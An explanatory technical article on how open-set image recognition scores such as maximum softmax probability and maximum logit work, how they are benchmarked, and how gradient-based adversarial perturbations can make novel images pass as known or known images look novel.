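# Adversarial attacks on familiarity scores in open-set recognition

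## How do familiarity scores tell known classes from unknown ones?

Open-set recognition (OSR) is the task of sorting images into the classes a classifier learned in training while flagging images that belong to none of them. An ordinary image classifier cannot flag such images because it spreads its output over a fixed list of classes and always picks the top one. For example, a network that learned only the ten digits will label a letter as a digit (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024, *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*).

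Open-set recognition systems commonly use a familiarity score, a number that summarises the classifier's output. It should be high for images from known classes (those in the training data) and low for images from novel classes (all others). If an image scores below some threshold, the system answers "unknown". An attacker can manipulate the score by slightly altering the image's pixels. If the known classes are digits, for example, the attacker can make a letter B pass as an 8 or make the system reject a genuine 8.

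Much of the research on these scores is described as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the wider task of flagging any input unlike the training data. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, use the example of a vehicle whose vision system learned to recognise cars by day. They call the appearance of a new category, such as a bicycle, semantic shift, and a change in how known categories look, such as when driving at night, covariate shift. OSR concerns only new categories, so it can be seen as a special case of OOD detection, except that it must also name the class of any image that belongs to a known one. OSR researchers usually split one dataset and hold back some of its classes, while OOD researchers usually take their novel images from a different dataset, where differences in texture or image quality may help the detector tell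 them apart.

### From logits to scores

The last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K raw numbers called logits, z₁, z₂ and so on, one per class. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Three familiarity scores follow directly:

- maximum softmax probability: MSP = maxᵢ pᵢ
- maximum logit score: MLS = maxᵢ zᵢ
- energy score: energy = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

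MSP is the largest softmax probability, and MLS is the largest logit. The energy score combines all the logits, though the exponential gives the largest one most of the weight. Its sign varies between papers. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a study of OSR among very similar classes, calls the version above "negative energy" because other authors define energy so that low values indicate known inputs.

Suppose a three-class network produces the logits 6, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5. MSP is then 403.4 / 413.5, or 0.976, MLS is 6, and the energy score is the natural logarithm of 413.5, about 6.02. Here is the same calculation after two simple changes to the logits:

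| Logits | MSP | MLS | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1 | 0.976 | 6 | 6.02 |
| 3, −1, −2 (subtract 3 from each) | 0.976 | 3 | 3.02 |
| 3, 1, 0.5 (halve each) | 0.821 | 3 | 3.20 |

For logits of 6, 2 and 1, subtracting 3 from each halves the maximum logit score (MLS) but doesn't change the maximum softmax probability (MSP), because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A change to an image that shifted all the logits equally would therefore affect an MLS detector's score but not an MSP detector's. Halving the logits lowers MSP too, because it also shrinks the differences. But MSP cannot exceed 1 and becomes less sensitive as it approaches that limit, so doubling the original logits doubles MLS but raises MSP only from 0.976 to 0.9996.

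MLS and energy stay much closer to each other. The sum inside the energy score is at least as large as its biggest term and at most K times that term. Taking logarithms gives

MLS ≤ energy ≤ MLS + log K

van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, use the upper half of this inequality in a proof about how training shapes a network's internal features. With ten classes the gap between the two scores cannot exceed 2.3. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, it cannot exceed 6.9. Usually it is far smaller, because the gap equals −log MSP exactly: about 0.02 when MSP is 0.976, and 0.69 when MSP is 0.5.

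A measured change in the energy score therefore also limits how MLS can have changed. If an attack raises the energy score by some amount, it must raise MLS by at least that amount minus log K, and the same holds for lowering. This bound is tight for large shifts on a network with few classes. For a shift of two or three units on an ImageNet network, it guarantees nothing, and estimating the change in MLS requires knowing how confident the classifier was before and after the attack.

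### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

The operator picks a threshold θ. If an image's familiarity score is at least θ, the system returns the top class; otherwise it returns "unknown". A higher threshold rejects more images from unknown classes, but also more from known ones.

In a made-up example, four images from known classes score 9, 7, 6 and 4, and four from novel classes score 8, 5, 3 and 2. With a threshold of θ = 5.5, the system accepts three of the four known images and wrongly accepts the novel image that scored 8. These counts can change with the threshold, which makes detectors awkward to compare.

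AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random known image scores above a random novel one. In the example, the known image scores higher in twelve of the sixteen known–novel pairs, so AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75 (many papers write 75%). Random guessing gives 0.5.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of novel images the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known images, so lower is better. With only four known images, the system has to accept all four, which lowers θ to 4. The novel images that scored 8 and 5 then pass, so FPR95 is 50%. The threshold depends only on the known images, which is practical because an operator has plenty of those and cannot collect the novel images in advance.

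If an attacker raises every novel score by 8, the novel images score between 10 and 16, above all the known ones. AUROC falls to 0 and FPR95 rises to 100%. This AUROC is worse than guessing, because the score still separates the two groups perfectly but in the wrong order.

### Why such simple scores became serious contenders

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel introduced MSP as a baseline in 2017. For some years, researchers reported that most new OSR methods beat it by wide margins. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) asked whether a well-trained ordinary classifier could do as well as these methods.

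Three methods, including plain MSP, were first trained with the same small network on the field's standard benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the network learned six classes and the other four served as novel ones. On TinyImageNet, it learned 20 classes and was tested against 180 novel ones. Each benchmark used five splits of the classes. Across methods and datasets, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC rose together, with a correlation of 0.95. Some researchers had expected the opposite because they reasoned that a very accurate classifier is fitted too closely to its training classes.

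The second test used existing networks of several designs, all trained to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 classes. From a larger version of the database, Vaze and colleagues chose two sets of 1,000 novel classes: an easy set far from the known classes in the database's tree of concepts, and a hard set close to them. The correlation was weaker than in the first test, at 0.63 on the easy set and 0.88 on the hard set. Among ResNets, a single family of networks, it was at least 0.99 on both.

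Better training raised the baseline, as it should if accuracy helps. Longer training, more varied distortion of the training images and softened training labels raised MSP's AUROC on TinyImageNet from the 57.7% in the earlier literature to 82.7%. The earlier figure was low partly because of too little training. Those models had made only 30 passes through the training data, and 100 passes with no other refinement gave 68.9%. Swapping MSP for MLS then added 0.3 points on TinyImageNet and 3.5 on CIFAR-10, where AUROC rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. When Vaze and colleagues gave the same improved training to ARPL+CS, a leading specialised method, its average was within 0.03 points of MLS's.

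They explain the advantage of MLS by the length of the network's feature vector, which the last layer multiplies by its weights to get the logits. A longer vector pointing in the same direction gives a larger top logit. Early in training on CIFAR-10, known and novel images had feature vectors of similar length, but those of the known images grew much more as training went on. The standard training loss is lower when vectors are long for images the network classifies correctly and short for images it is uncertain about, and novel images tend to be among the uncertain ones. Softmax then removes much of this information about length. This explanation fits the familiarity hypothesis, which *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) describes as the idea that networks detect novelty by the absence of familiar features.

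The link between accuracy and open-set performance has held up less well than the baselines themselves. Wang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, compared different training methods and found a positive relation on small datasets but an inverse one on large datasets. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) covers many pretrained networks and concludes that accuracy is not a reliable guide, although the detectors it tests measure distances between features rather than confidence. According to *ICONIC-444* (2026), which presents a dataset of 3.1 million images, larger or newer networks do not automatically detect OOD inputs better. However, *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) again finds that the more accurate of two video classifiers does better on open-set tests, and that applying the softmax hurts performance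 compared with using raw logits. These results suggest that accuracy predicts open-set performance among networks that share a design and a training recipe, but much less well across networks that differ in these respects.

### How MSP and MLS compare on unaltered images

MLS keeps its lead on small benchmarks. Wang and colleagues averaged results from four OSR tests built from CIFAR and TinyImageNet and found that MLS and energy performed equally well, both about 1.4 points of AUROC above MSP. Van den Bergh and colleagues likewise found MLS up to 2.2 points ahead on small CIFAR tests, using a measure that also gives credit for naming the known class correctly.

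At ImageNet scale, MLS mostly loses its lead. For novel classes, Wang and colleagues found the three scores within 0.1 points of one another. MLS stayed ahead only on covariate shift, which is not what OSR aims to detect, with an average AUROC of 77.9% against 75.5% for MSP. In *GHOST*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) tested two large ImageNet networks against four sets of novel images. In all eight pairings, MSP had the higher AUROC but MLS had a slightly lower FPR95. Energy did worse. On NINCO, a set whose makers checked that its images contain no ImageNet objects, repeated samples with one of the networks gave average AUROCs of 0.825 for MSP, 0.782 for MLS and 0.738 for energy.

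*COSTARR*, from an overlapping team, tested five networks on four novel sets, and MSP beat MLS in all twenty combinations. It used a combined measure, the area under the open-set classification rate curve, which counts a known image as a success only if the system both accepts it and names it correctly. MSP may do better on such a measure because it tends to be low for known images that the classifier gets wrong. Vaze and colleagues had seen a hint of this on TinyImageNet, where a lightly trained network did better with MLS on AUROC but better with MSP on the combined measure.

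In the most recent large comparison, neither MLS nor MSP was consistently better. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched ImageNet's validation set for mislabelled pictures and kept 655 that show something outside the dataset's 1,000 classes. MLS had a lower FPR95 than MSP on seven of eight classifiers. MSP had a higher AUROC on four, a lower one on three, and tied on one.

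| Study and novel images | Measure | MSP | MLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, four small OSR tests | AUROC | 88.9% | 90.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, novel ImageNet and bird classes | AUROC | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Rabinowitz and colleagues (*GHOST*), NINCO, MAE-H network | AUROC | 83% | 79% |
| Same | FPR95 | 65% | 62% |
| Rozumnyi and colleagues, Fi-ImageNet-1k, EVA02-L network | AUROC | 74.4% | 72.0% |
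| Same | FPR95 | 70.5% | 67.8% |

AUROC and FPR95 can disagree like this because AUROC uses the whole ranking, whereas FPR95 depends on where the lowest-scoring 5% of known images fall. The length of the feature vectors may explain why MLS does comparatively worse at scale. *SmoothOperator* cites the observation that on large models novel images tend to have longer vectors than known ones, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 pattern. *COSTARR* disputes that there is a consistent pattern in either direction. If the direction does vary between networks, using length in the score will help on some networks and hurt on others.

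None of these detectors performs well on hard cases. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on each of the eight classifiers, and the best of the 168 combinations accepted 64.4% of the novel images at the FPR95 threshold. MSP accepted between 70.5% and 85.8%. On NINCO, the best detector for the EVA02-L network accepted only 16.9%. An attacker who can choose the novel image may therefore have little need to alter it, so any experiment on attacks has to report the detector's performance both with and without the attack.

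### The attacks in outline

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary image file.

The basic methods use the gradient of the score S with respect to the image x, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction that would raise the score. Computing it directly requires access to the network's parameters. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size:

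x′ = x + ε · sign(∇S(x))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇S(xₜ)))

Here "clip" sets any pixel value that is more than ε from the original image, or outside the valid range, to the nearest allowed value. PGD is usually the stronger of the two attacks because the gradient at the starting image is reliable only near that image, and PGD's later steps can correct the direction.

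In a false familiarity attack, the attacker starts with a novel image and uses the plus sign to try to raise the score above the threshold, so that the system accepts the image as known. In a false novelty attack, the attacker starts with a known image and uses the minus sign to try to push the score below the threshold, so that the system rejects an image it should recognise. Attackers can also follow the gradient of another quantity that changes the score indirectly. The change in score can be small in either direction. In the example above, where the threshold is 5.5, the novel image that scored 5 has to gain only half a unit.

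## Why can a tiny change to an image shift its familiarity score?

An attack may move an image's familiarity score across the threshold by changing each pixel value by only one or two steps out of 255, which few people would notice. This is possible partly because of what the score measures and partly because of how a network combines thousands of pixel values into one number.

### The familiarity hypothesis

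In 2022 Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain why the maximum logit score (MLS) works well. Under this hypothesis, an image scores low mainly because it lacks familiar features, and only to a small extent because it contains new ones.

A feature here is the output of one unit in the layer just before the logits. During training, each unit comes to respond to some pattern, or combination of patterns, that helps to tell the known classes apart. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the feature values, the logit for class k is their weighted sum plus a constant:

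zₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ hⱼ + bₖ

An object from a novel class tends to activate fewer of the features that carry positive weights for any known class, so all the logits stay low, including the maximum. The new object's distinctive traits may not affect the score, because the network learned no features for them in training.

In a made-up example, a classifier computes its dog logit from a fur feature with weight 2 and a muzzle feature with weight 3, and no other class has a higher logit:

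| Image | Fur | Muzzle | Dog logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in full view | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Dog mostly hidden by a fence | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Teapot (novel) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Teapot beside a dog | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Fox (novel) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 6.6 |

With a threshold of 5, the system correctly accepts the visible dog and rejects the teapot. But even without an attacker, it makes three mistakes: it rejects the hidden dog, accepts the fox, and misses the teapot beside a dog.

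### Evidence from unaltered images

Vaze and colleagues had found that novel images have shorter feature vectors than known ones on CIFAR-10. To see which features account for the difference, Dietterich and Guyer trained a DenseNet, a common type of image network, on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features with a value above 1. Known images had about 10 on average and novel images about 6. Novel images also had fewer features above every other cut-off except the very lowest.

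This count doesn't show whether the missing features describe the object or its background. To find out, they used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. They trained their network on eight classes, including birds, boats and trains, and treated seven others, including cats and buses, as novel. Only 3,794 photographs were suitable, so they added 295,434 ImageNet pictures of matching classes. They blurred the object in each image of a known class, left the background sharp, and recorded how every feature changed.

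Dietterich and Guyer call a feature a presence feature if blurring the object lowers its value, and an absence feature if blurring raises it. Either kind can have a positive or negative weight for a given class, which makes four types. For image 838, the novel image with the lowest MLS, the last column below shows how far each type pulls the logit below the average for known images of the class.

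| Feature type | Value when the object is blurred | Weight | Drop in logit, image 838 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | falls | positive | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | rises | negative | 1.114 |
| Positive absence | rises | positive | 0.050 |
| Negative presence | falls | negative | 0.130 |

Missing positive presence features make up 83% of the total drop of 7.526, while the negative presence row makes up less than 2%. If the score responded to novelty directly, that row should be large, because the new object should activate features with negative weights.

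Image 838 is an extreme case, but positive presence features also produced nearly all the variation in score across the 857 novel images. In the highest-scoring novel images, these features contributed more than they did in the average known image. A false familiarity attack is meant to produce this same condition. The experiment was limited by its weak detector, which had an AUROC of 0.671, and by its use of blurring, which can miss features that respond to shape because it leaves an object's outline visible.

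Dietterich and Guyer also tested predictions of the hypothesis. Hiding the object in a known image should make the image look novel. When they blurred the objects in known images and left the novel images sharp, AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540, close to guessing. More varied training should help because it gives the network more specific features. On CIFAR-100, adding 80 extra classes to the ten known ones during training raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, although the score still used only the logits for the ten known classes.

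The evidence for their prediction about the Mahalanobis method is weaker. This method scores an image by the distance from its feature vector to the nearest class average, and it weights the features in the same way for every class. MLS uses class-specific weights, so Dietterich and Guyer expected it to do better, and it did, by 0.883 to 0.597 on CIFAR-10. But *Mahalanobis++* (2025) links much of the method's trouble to the length of the feature vectors. Halving the length for novel images made every one of them pass as known, and normalising the length greatly improved detection. The poor result may therefore be due more to vector length than to irrelevant features.

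*Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) reports a result from outside image recognition, in which a network classified readings from an electronic nose. The network was almost as confident about a withheld class as about the known ones, and its softmax confidence gave an AUROC of 0.567. A Mahalanobis distance computed from the same network's features gave 0.971, so the features held information about novelty that the confidence score did not reflect.

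### Information that the logits leave out

*COSTARR*, by Rabinowitz and colleagues, proposes an attenuation hypothesis about the many small weights in a network's last layer. According to this hypothesis, training separates the known classes by shrinking each class's weights on features that matter for other classes. These features then barely affect that class's logit, so unusual activity in them goes undetected. If the activity is strong enough, it can even overcome the small weights and produce a large logit for an unknown object.

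One example compares images of a known ImageNet class with the novel images that a network most confidently assigned to it. The average logits were 8.959 for the known images and 8.143 for the novel ones, too close to separate the groups reliably. The COSTARR score also measures how closely an image's features, before and after weighting, match the average pattern for the class. It averaged 0.647 for the known images and 0.369 for the novel ones.

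To test the hypothesis, Rabinowitz and colleagues removed parts of the method and compared the results on NINCO, using the combined measure of rejection and correct naming:

| Version | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|
| MLS | 0.625 | 0.706 |
| Weighted features only | 0.365 | 0.807 |
| Raw features only | 0.681 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.812 |

The raw features clearly help on ResNet-50, but the reduced versions also choose the class by similarity, so known images assigned to the wrong class may explain part of the gap. On Hiera-H, the larger network, the weighted features alone do almost as well, and far better than MLS. Summing the weighted features into a single logit seems to lose more information there than the small weights do.

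The attenuation and familiarity hypotheses give the same account of what MLS detects but explain the cause of its limitation differently. Dietterich and Guyer write that the limitation seems inherent in learning features without any novel classes, whereas the COSTARR results show that ordinary features already contain some usable signs of novelty.

This doesn't show that COSTARR is harder to attack, because Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it only on unaltered images. An attacker could follow the gradient of its score just as they could follow the gradient of a logit. Van den Bergh and colleagues point out that no later processing can separate known and novel images whose features overlap. An attack that moved a novel image's whole feature vector into the range of a known class would therefore defeat both COSTARR and MLS, though it would have to control many more values than an attack on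 one logit.

Novel images don't always produce less activity than familiar ones. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) describes photographs of plants and animals that triggered abnormally high feature values in an ImageNet network. The suggested cause is batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit using averages from the training images. When the rescaling used averages from the novel images instead, the abnormal values disappeared. An image can produce very high values in some features while lacking other, familiar features, and those high values can raise a logit even if the image doesn't resemble any known class.

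### The familiarity trap

The fox in the made-up example is a case of the "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently mistakes a novel class for a similar known one. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues use this term in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*. They trained networks on 745 bird species and, separately, on 1,501 insect species, then grouped the novel species by how far they are from the known ones in the biological classification.

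Novel species from the same genus as a known one were the hardest to detect. On these species, MLS reached an AUROC of only 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects, but it still did better than measuring the distance to the nearest training image or the disagreement among several networks. Plants and fungi were harder to reject than distantly related animals, even though they are the least related to the known species. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants look familiar because they often appear in the background of the training photographs.

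Both results fit the familiarity hypothesis. A new species of warbler has most of the features that known warblers have, and a leaf in the background counts towards familiarity as much as a feather does. These images were unaltered, so we can only infer that an attacker would find close relatives of the known classes easiest to disguise.

### Why raising a score should be easier than lowering it

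Dietterich and Guyer predicted two kinds of attack but tested neither. They expected existing methods such as FGSM to make it very easy to raise the logit of at least one class, which would hide a novel object. They also thought attacks might be able to lower enough logits to cause false alarms. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) later confirmed in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* that raising a logit is very easy.

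The difference in difficulty arises because MLS uses the maximum logit as the score. An attacker can make a novel image pass by raising any one logit to the threshold, and can pick whichever class responds best. Making a known image fail requires bringing every logit below the threshold, so lowering the top one is not enough if another takes its place. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that a single perturbation usually cannot line up with the weights of all the classes at once.

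Standard training adds a further obstacle. In the PASCAL network, the weights from each feature to the different classes added up to almost zero, so the sum of all the logits stays nearly constant however the features change. An attack that lowers some logits therefore raises others. The maximum logit can never fall below the average, which gives MLS a lower limit but no matching upper limit. The lower limit offers little protection, however, because an attacker only needs to push the score below the threshold, which is normally well above the average logit.

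Overlap between classes also links their logits. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 logits from only 512 features, so the classes cannot all have independent directions in feature space. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show how attacks exploit this overlap, using one perturbation to raise the target class's logit and lower the original class's. In small networks built for the purpose, they calculated the best perturbation from the class directions. Its average cosine similarity to the perturbation PGD found was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, while random perturbations scored about 0.

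Stevinson and colleagues measured wrong labels rather than changes in familiarity scores. An attack that moves a known image from one confident label to another may hardly change its MLS. The overlap may even hinder an attacker who wants to lower MLS, since suppressing one class can raise the logit of a neighbouring class.

### How small changes add up

Suppose an attacker changes pixel value i by δᵢ. If the logit z is roughly linear near the original image, its new value is

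z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ

where gᵢ is the logit's gradient for that pixel value. An FGSM step uses the whole budget ε on every pixel value, always in the direction that raises the logit. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the gain is the largest possible:

ε × Σᵢ |gᵢ|

A 64 by 64 colour image, the size used in TinyImageNet, has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values. Suppose, for illustration, that the gradients have an average absolute value of 0.01. Their absolute values then sum to 122.88, and a budget of 2/255 gives a gain of about 0.96, even though each pixel value contributes less than 0.0001 on average.

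A gain of that size could matter because the average logits in the COSTARR illustration were only 0.82 apart. It can also affect the maximum softmax probability (MSP). For example, with logits of 3, 1 and 0.5, raising only the first by 0.96 increases MSP from 0.821 to 0.923.

Random noise of the same size does far less because its effects mostly cancel. If every gradient in the example has size 0.01 and the noise adds or subtracts ε at random, the typical change in the logit is about 0.009, less than a hundredth of the change from the attack. A classifier can therefore be stable under ordinary camera noise and still be easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar contrast on handwritten digits. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images, and networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size did about as badly, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%.

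Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples when an input has many dimensions, because small changes across those dimensions add up. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Small changes can also add up inside a network. In experiments on small models, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) finds that vulnerability generally increases as a model packs more features into each dimension. It attributes this to small changes in many overlapping features, which add up to a large change in one.

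The gain may grow more slowly with the number of pixels than the simple formula might suggest. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) notes that units with more inputs usually start with smaller weights. It proves that, for many common designs, the sum of absolute gradients in an untrained network grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A 224 by 224 image has 12.25 times as many values as a 64 by 64 one. If the logit follows the same rule, the gain in the example would rise from 0.96 to about 3.4, compared with 11.8 if it grew in proportion to the number of values.

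Their results concern the training loss, so applying them to a logit means assuming that its gradients behave similarly. In their experiments, the dependence on image size persisted after training but weakened under stronger regularisation, which penalises large gradients. They also found that training beyond the point of lowest loss can improve accuracy while severely damaging robustness. Longer training was one of the changes that made MSP and MLS competitive on unaltered images, so a change that helps produce a good familiarity score may also make the score easier to attack.

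The linear formula is only a local estimate. Many image networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear within small regions of the input space. The gradient can change whenever the image crosses into another region, so the actual gain may be smaller or larger than the estimate.

### Confidence away from the training data

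Standard training adjusts a network's output on images of known classes but has no term that penalises high confidence on anything else. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) states that models trained this way often lack any mechanism to regulate their confidence on unknown classes. Low scores on ordinary novel images are a by-product of the features the network happens to learn.

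Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove how badly this can go wrong. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, so αx eventually enters one that it never leaves. Inside that region each logit is a straight-line function of α:

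zₖ(αx) = α (vₖ · x) + aₖ

Here vₖ and aₖ are fixed for the region. The gap between the class with the steepest line and the others keeps growing, so MSP approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical vₖ in any region, a very mild condition for a trained network. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax does not stop MSP from approaching 1, because their differences still grow without limit.

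Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, which behave differently. The units in these networks respond less the further an input lies from the training examples. Far from the data, the networks assign nearly equal probability to every class.

Real images have a fixed range of pixel values, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues therefore tried the same construction on random noise. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median multiplier needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1, which pushes many pixels out of range. After they moved those pixels back into range, 99.9% of the noise images still had a confidence above 95%.

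They also ran PGD on smoothed noise images to raise MSP, using 200 steps and a budget of 0.3, or about 76 of the 255 steps in pixel value. This is a much larger budget than in the example above, and the starting images were noise instead of photographs of novel objects. The networks had standard training, with no defence:

| Training data | Mean MSP, noise | Mean MSP, attacked noise | AUROC, noise | AUROC, attacked noise |
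|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.463 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.720 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.827 | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.000 |

On MNIST, the detector separated ordinary noise from digits almost perfectly. After the attack, it gave nearly all the noise higher familiarity scores than the digits, although Hein and colleagues found no digit-like structure in the altered images.

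## How are the attacks constructed?

In an ordinary adversarial attack, the attacker tries to make a classifier mislabel an image by changing the image's pixels to increase the training loss. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives this loss as −log p for the true class y, so the attacker needs to know y. This method can't be used on a novel image, because none of the classifier's classes is correct for it.

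An attacker can instead use the familiarity score to guide the search, which requires no label. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) calls the PGD version of the false familiarity attack PGD-max and the PGD version of the false novelty attack PGD-min.

Known images have a true class, so a misclassification attack can be used on them. But it is a poor way to make them look novel, because it tends to replace one confident answer with another. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests whether MSP is higher for clean images than for images under an ordinary PGD attack. The AUROC, which would be above 0.5 if the attack usually lowered confidence, was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At the larger budget, a random attacked image had a higher MSP than a random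 clean one about 98% of the time.

Attacks on the label and on the detector also have different effects. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested both on a CIFAR-10 network with an existing defence. The attack on the label cut accuracy to 41.9% but left the detector with an AUROC of 0.813. The attack on the detector cut AUROC to 0.544 but left accuracy at 77.7%.

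An attacker may also want a known image to receive the wrong label and still pass as known. *TriScore* (2026) describes an attack that adds two gradients, one to change the label and one to keep the detector classifying the image as known. The attack first scales both gradients to the same length, so that a single weight controls the balance between the two aims.

### Four objectives

The score itself is not always the best quantity to follow. Enevoldsen and colleagues studied four objectives, each a function of the logits:

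- maximum logit: maxₖ zₖ
- 2-norm: ‖z‖ = √(Σₖ zₖ²)
- log-MSP: log maxₖ pₖ
- sum of exponentials: Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The attacker maximises an objective to cause false familiarity and minimises it to cause false novelty. Enevoldsen and colleagues proposed the maximum logit and the 2-norm as objectives for both attacks, log-MSP for false familiarity, and the sum of exponentials for false novelty.

To see what each objective does, it helps to split its gradient into two parts. By the chain rule, the gradient of an objective L with respect to the image x is

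∇ₓL = Σₖ (∂L/∂zₖ) · ∇ₓzₖ

The term ∇ₓzₖ shows how the pixels affect the logit for class k and is the same for every objective. The term ∂L/∂zₖ is the weight that the attack gives to that class. Suppose a classifier gives an image the logits 5.0 for cat, 4.8 for dog and 1.0 for truck:

| Objective | Weight on class k | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 1 for the top class, 0 for the others | 1 | 0 | 0 |
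| 2-norm | zₖ / ‖z‖ | 0.714 | 0.685 | 0.143 |
| Log-MSP | 1 − pₖ for the top class, −pₖ for the others | 0.456 | −0.446 | −0.010 |
| Sum of exponentials | exp(zₖ) | 148.4 | 121.5 | 2.7 |

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the final pixel gradient, so only the relative sizes and signs within a row affect the attack.

### Where each objective fails

The maximum logit suits attacks that create false familiarity, because if another class overtakes the top one, the score is higher still. It is less suited to creating false novelty, because it ignores every class except the top one. If the cat logit is 5.0 and the dog logit is 4.8, lowering the cat logit can reduce the score by only 0.2. Dog then becomes the top class, and lowering the cat logit further doesn't change the score.

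The 2-norm gives cat and dog almost equal weight, so a false novelty attack lowers both. The norm's weakness is that squaring removes the sign of each logit. With logits of 2, −6 and −1, the weights are 0.31, −0.94 and −0.16, so a false familiarity attack would mostly push the −6 further down, which does not help raise the maximum. If every logit is negative, the attack pushes them all down, including the maximum, which it should raise. Enevoldsen and colleagues point out this problem but rarely encountered it in their experiments.

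In a false novelty attack, the 2-norm also has a minimum of zero, reached when every logit is zero. Minimizing the norm therefore raises negative logits toward zero, and pushing the top logit below zero does not reduce the norm further. This limits the attacker only if the detector's threshold is negative.

Log-MSP comes from ODIN, a detector that Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Its weights follow from the earlier relation log MSP = MLS − energy. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) derives this relation with the opposite sign for energy. The derivative of MLS with respect to the logit of class k is 1 if k is the top class and 0 otherwise, and the derivative of the energy score is pₖ. Subtracting the second from the first gives the weights in the table.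 MSP and its logarithm always rise and fall together, so an FGSM step on either produces the same image.

An attacker can also raise log-MSP by lowering the ordinary training loss, −log p, with the model's own top class as the label, so no true label is needed. *Adversarial Threats to Automatic Modulation Open Set Recognition in Wireless Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this method against two of the detectors it attacks, in systems that recognise types of radio signal.

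Log-MSP is a good objective against an MSP detector but can be a poor one against an MLS detector. Its weights on the logits sum to zero, so it increases when the other logits fall as well as when the top one rises. If an attack changes the logits from 3, 1 and 0.5 to 2.5, −2 and −2, MSP rises from 0.821 to 0.978 while MLS falls from 3 to 2.5.

In the other direction, MSP cannot fall below 1/K, because K probabilities that sum to one average 1/K and the largest is at least the average. With 20 known classes, the minimum is 0.05. MSP reaches its minimum when all the logits are equal, whatever their value. For example, logits of 5, 5 and 5 give the lowest possible MSP for three classes but an MLS of 5.

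The weights for log-MSP also shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. At logits of 6, 2 and 1, the weight on the top class is only 0.024. This has little effect on FGSM or PGD, which don't use the size of the gradient, but it would slow an attack whose steps were proportional to the gradient.

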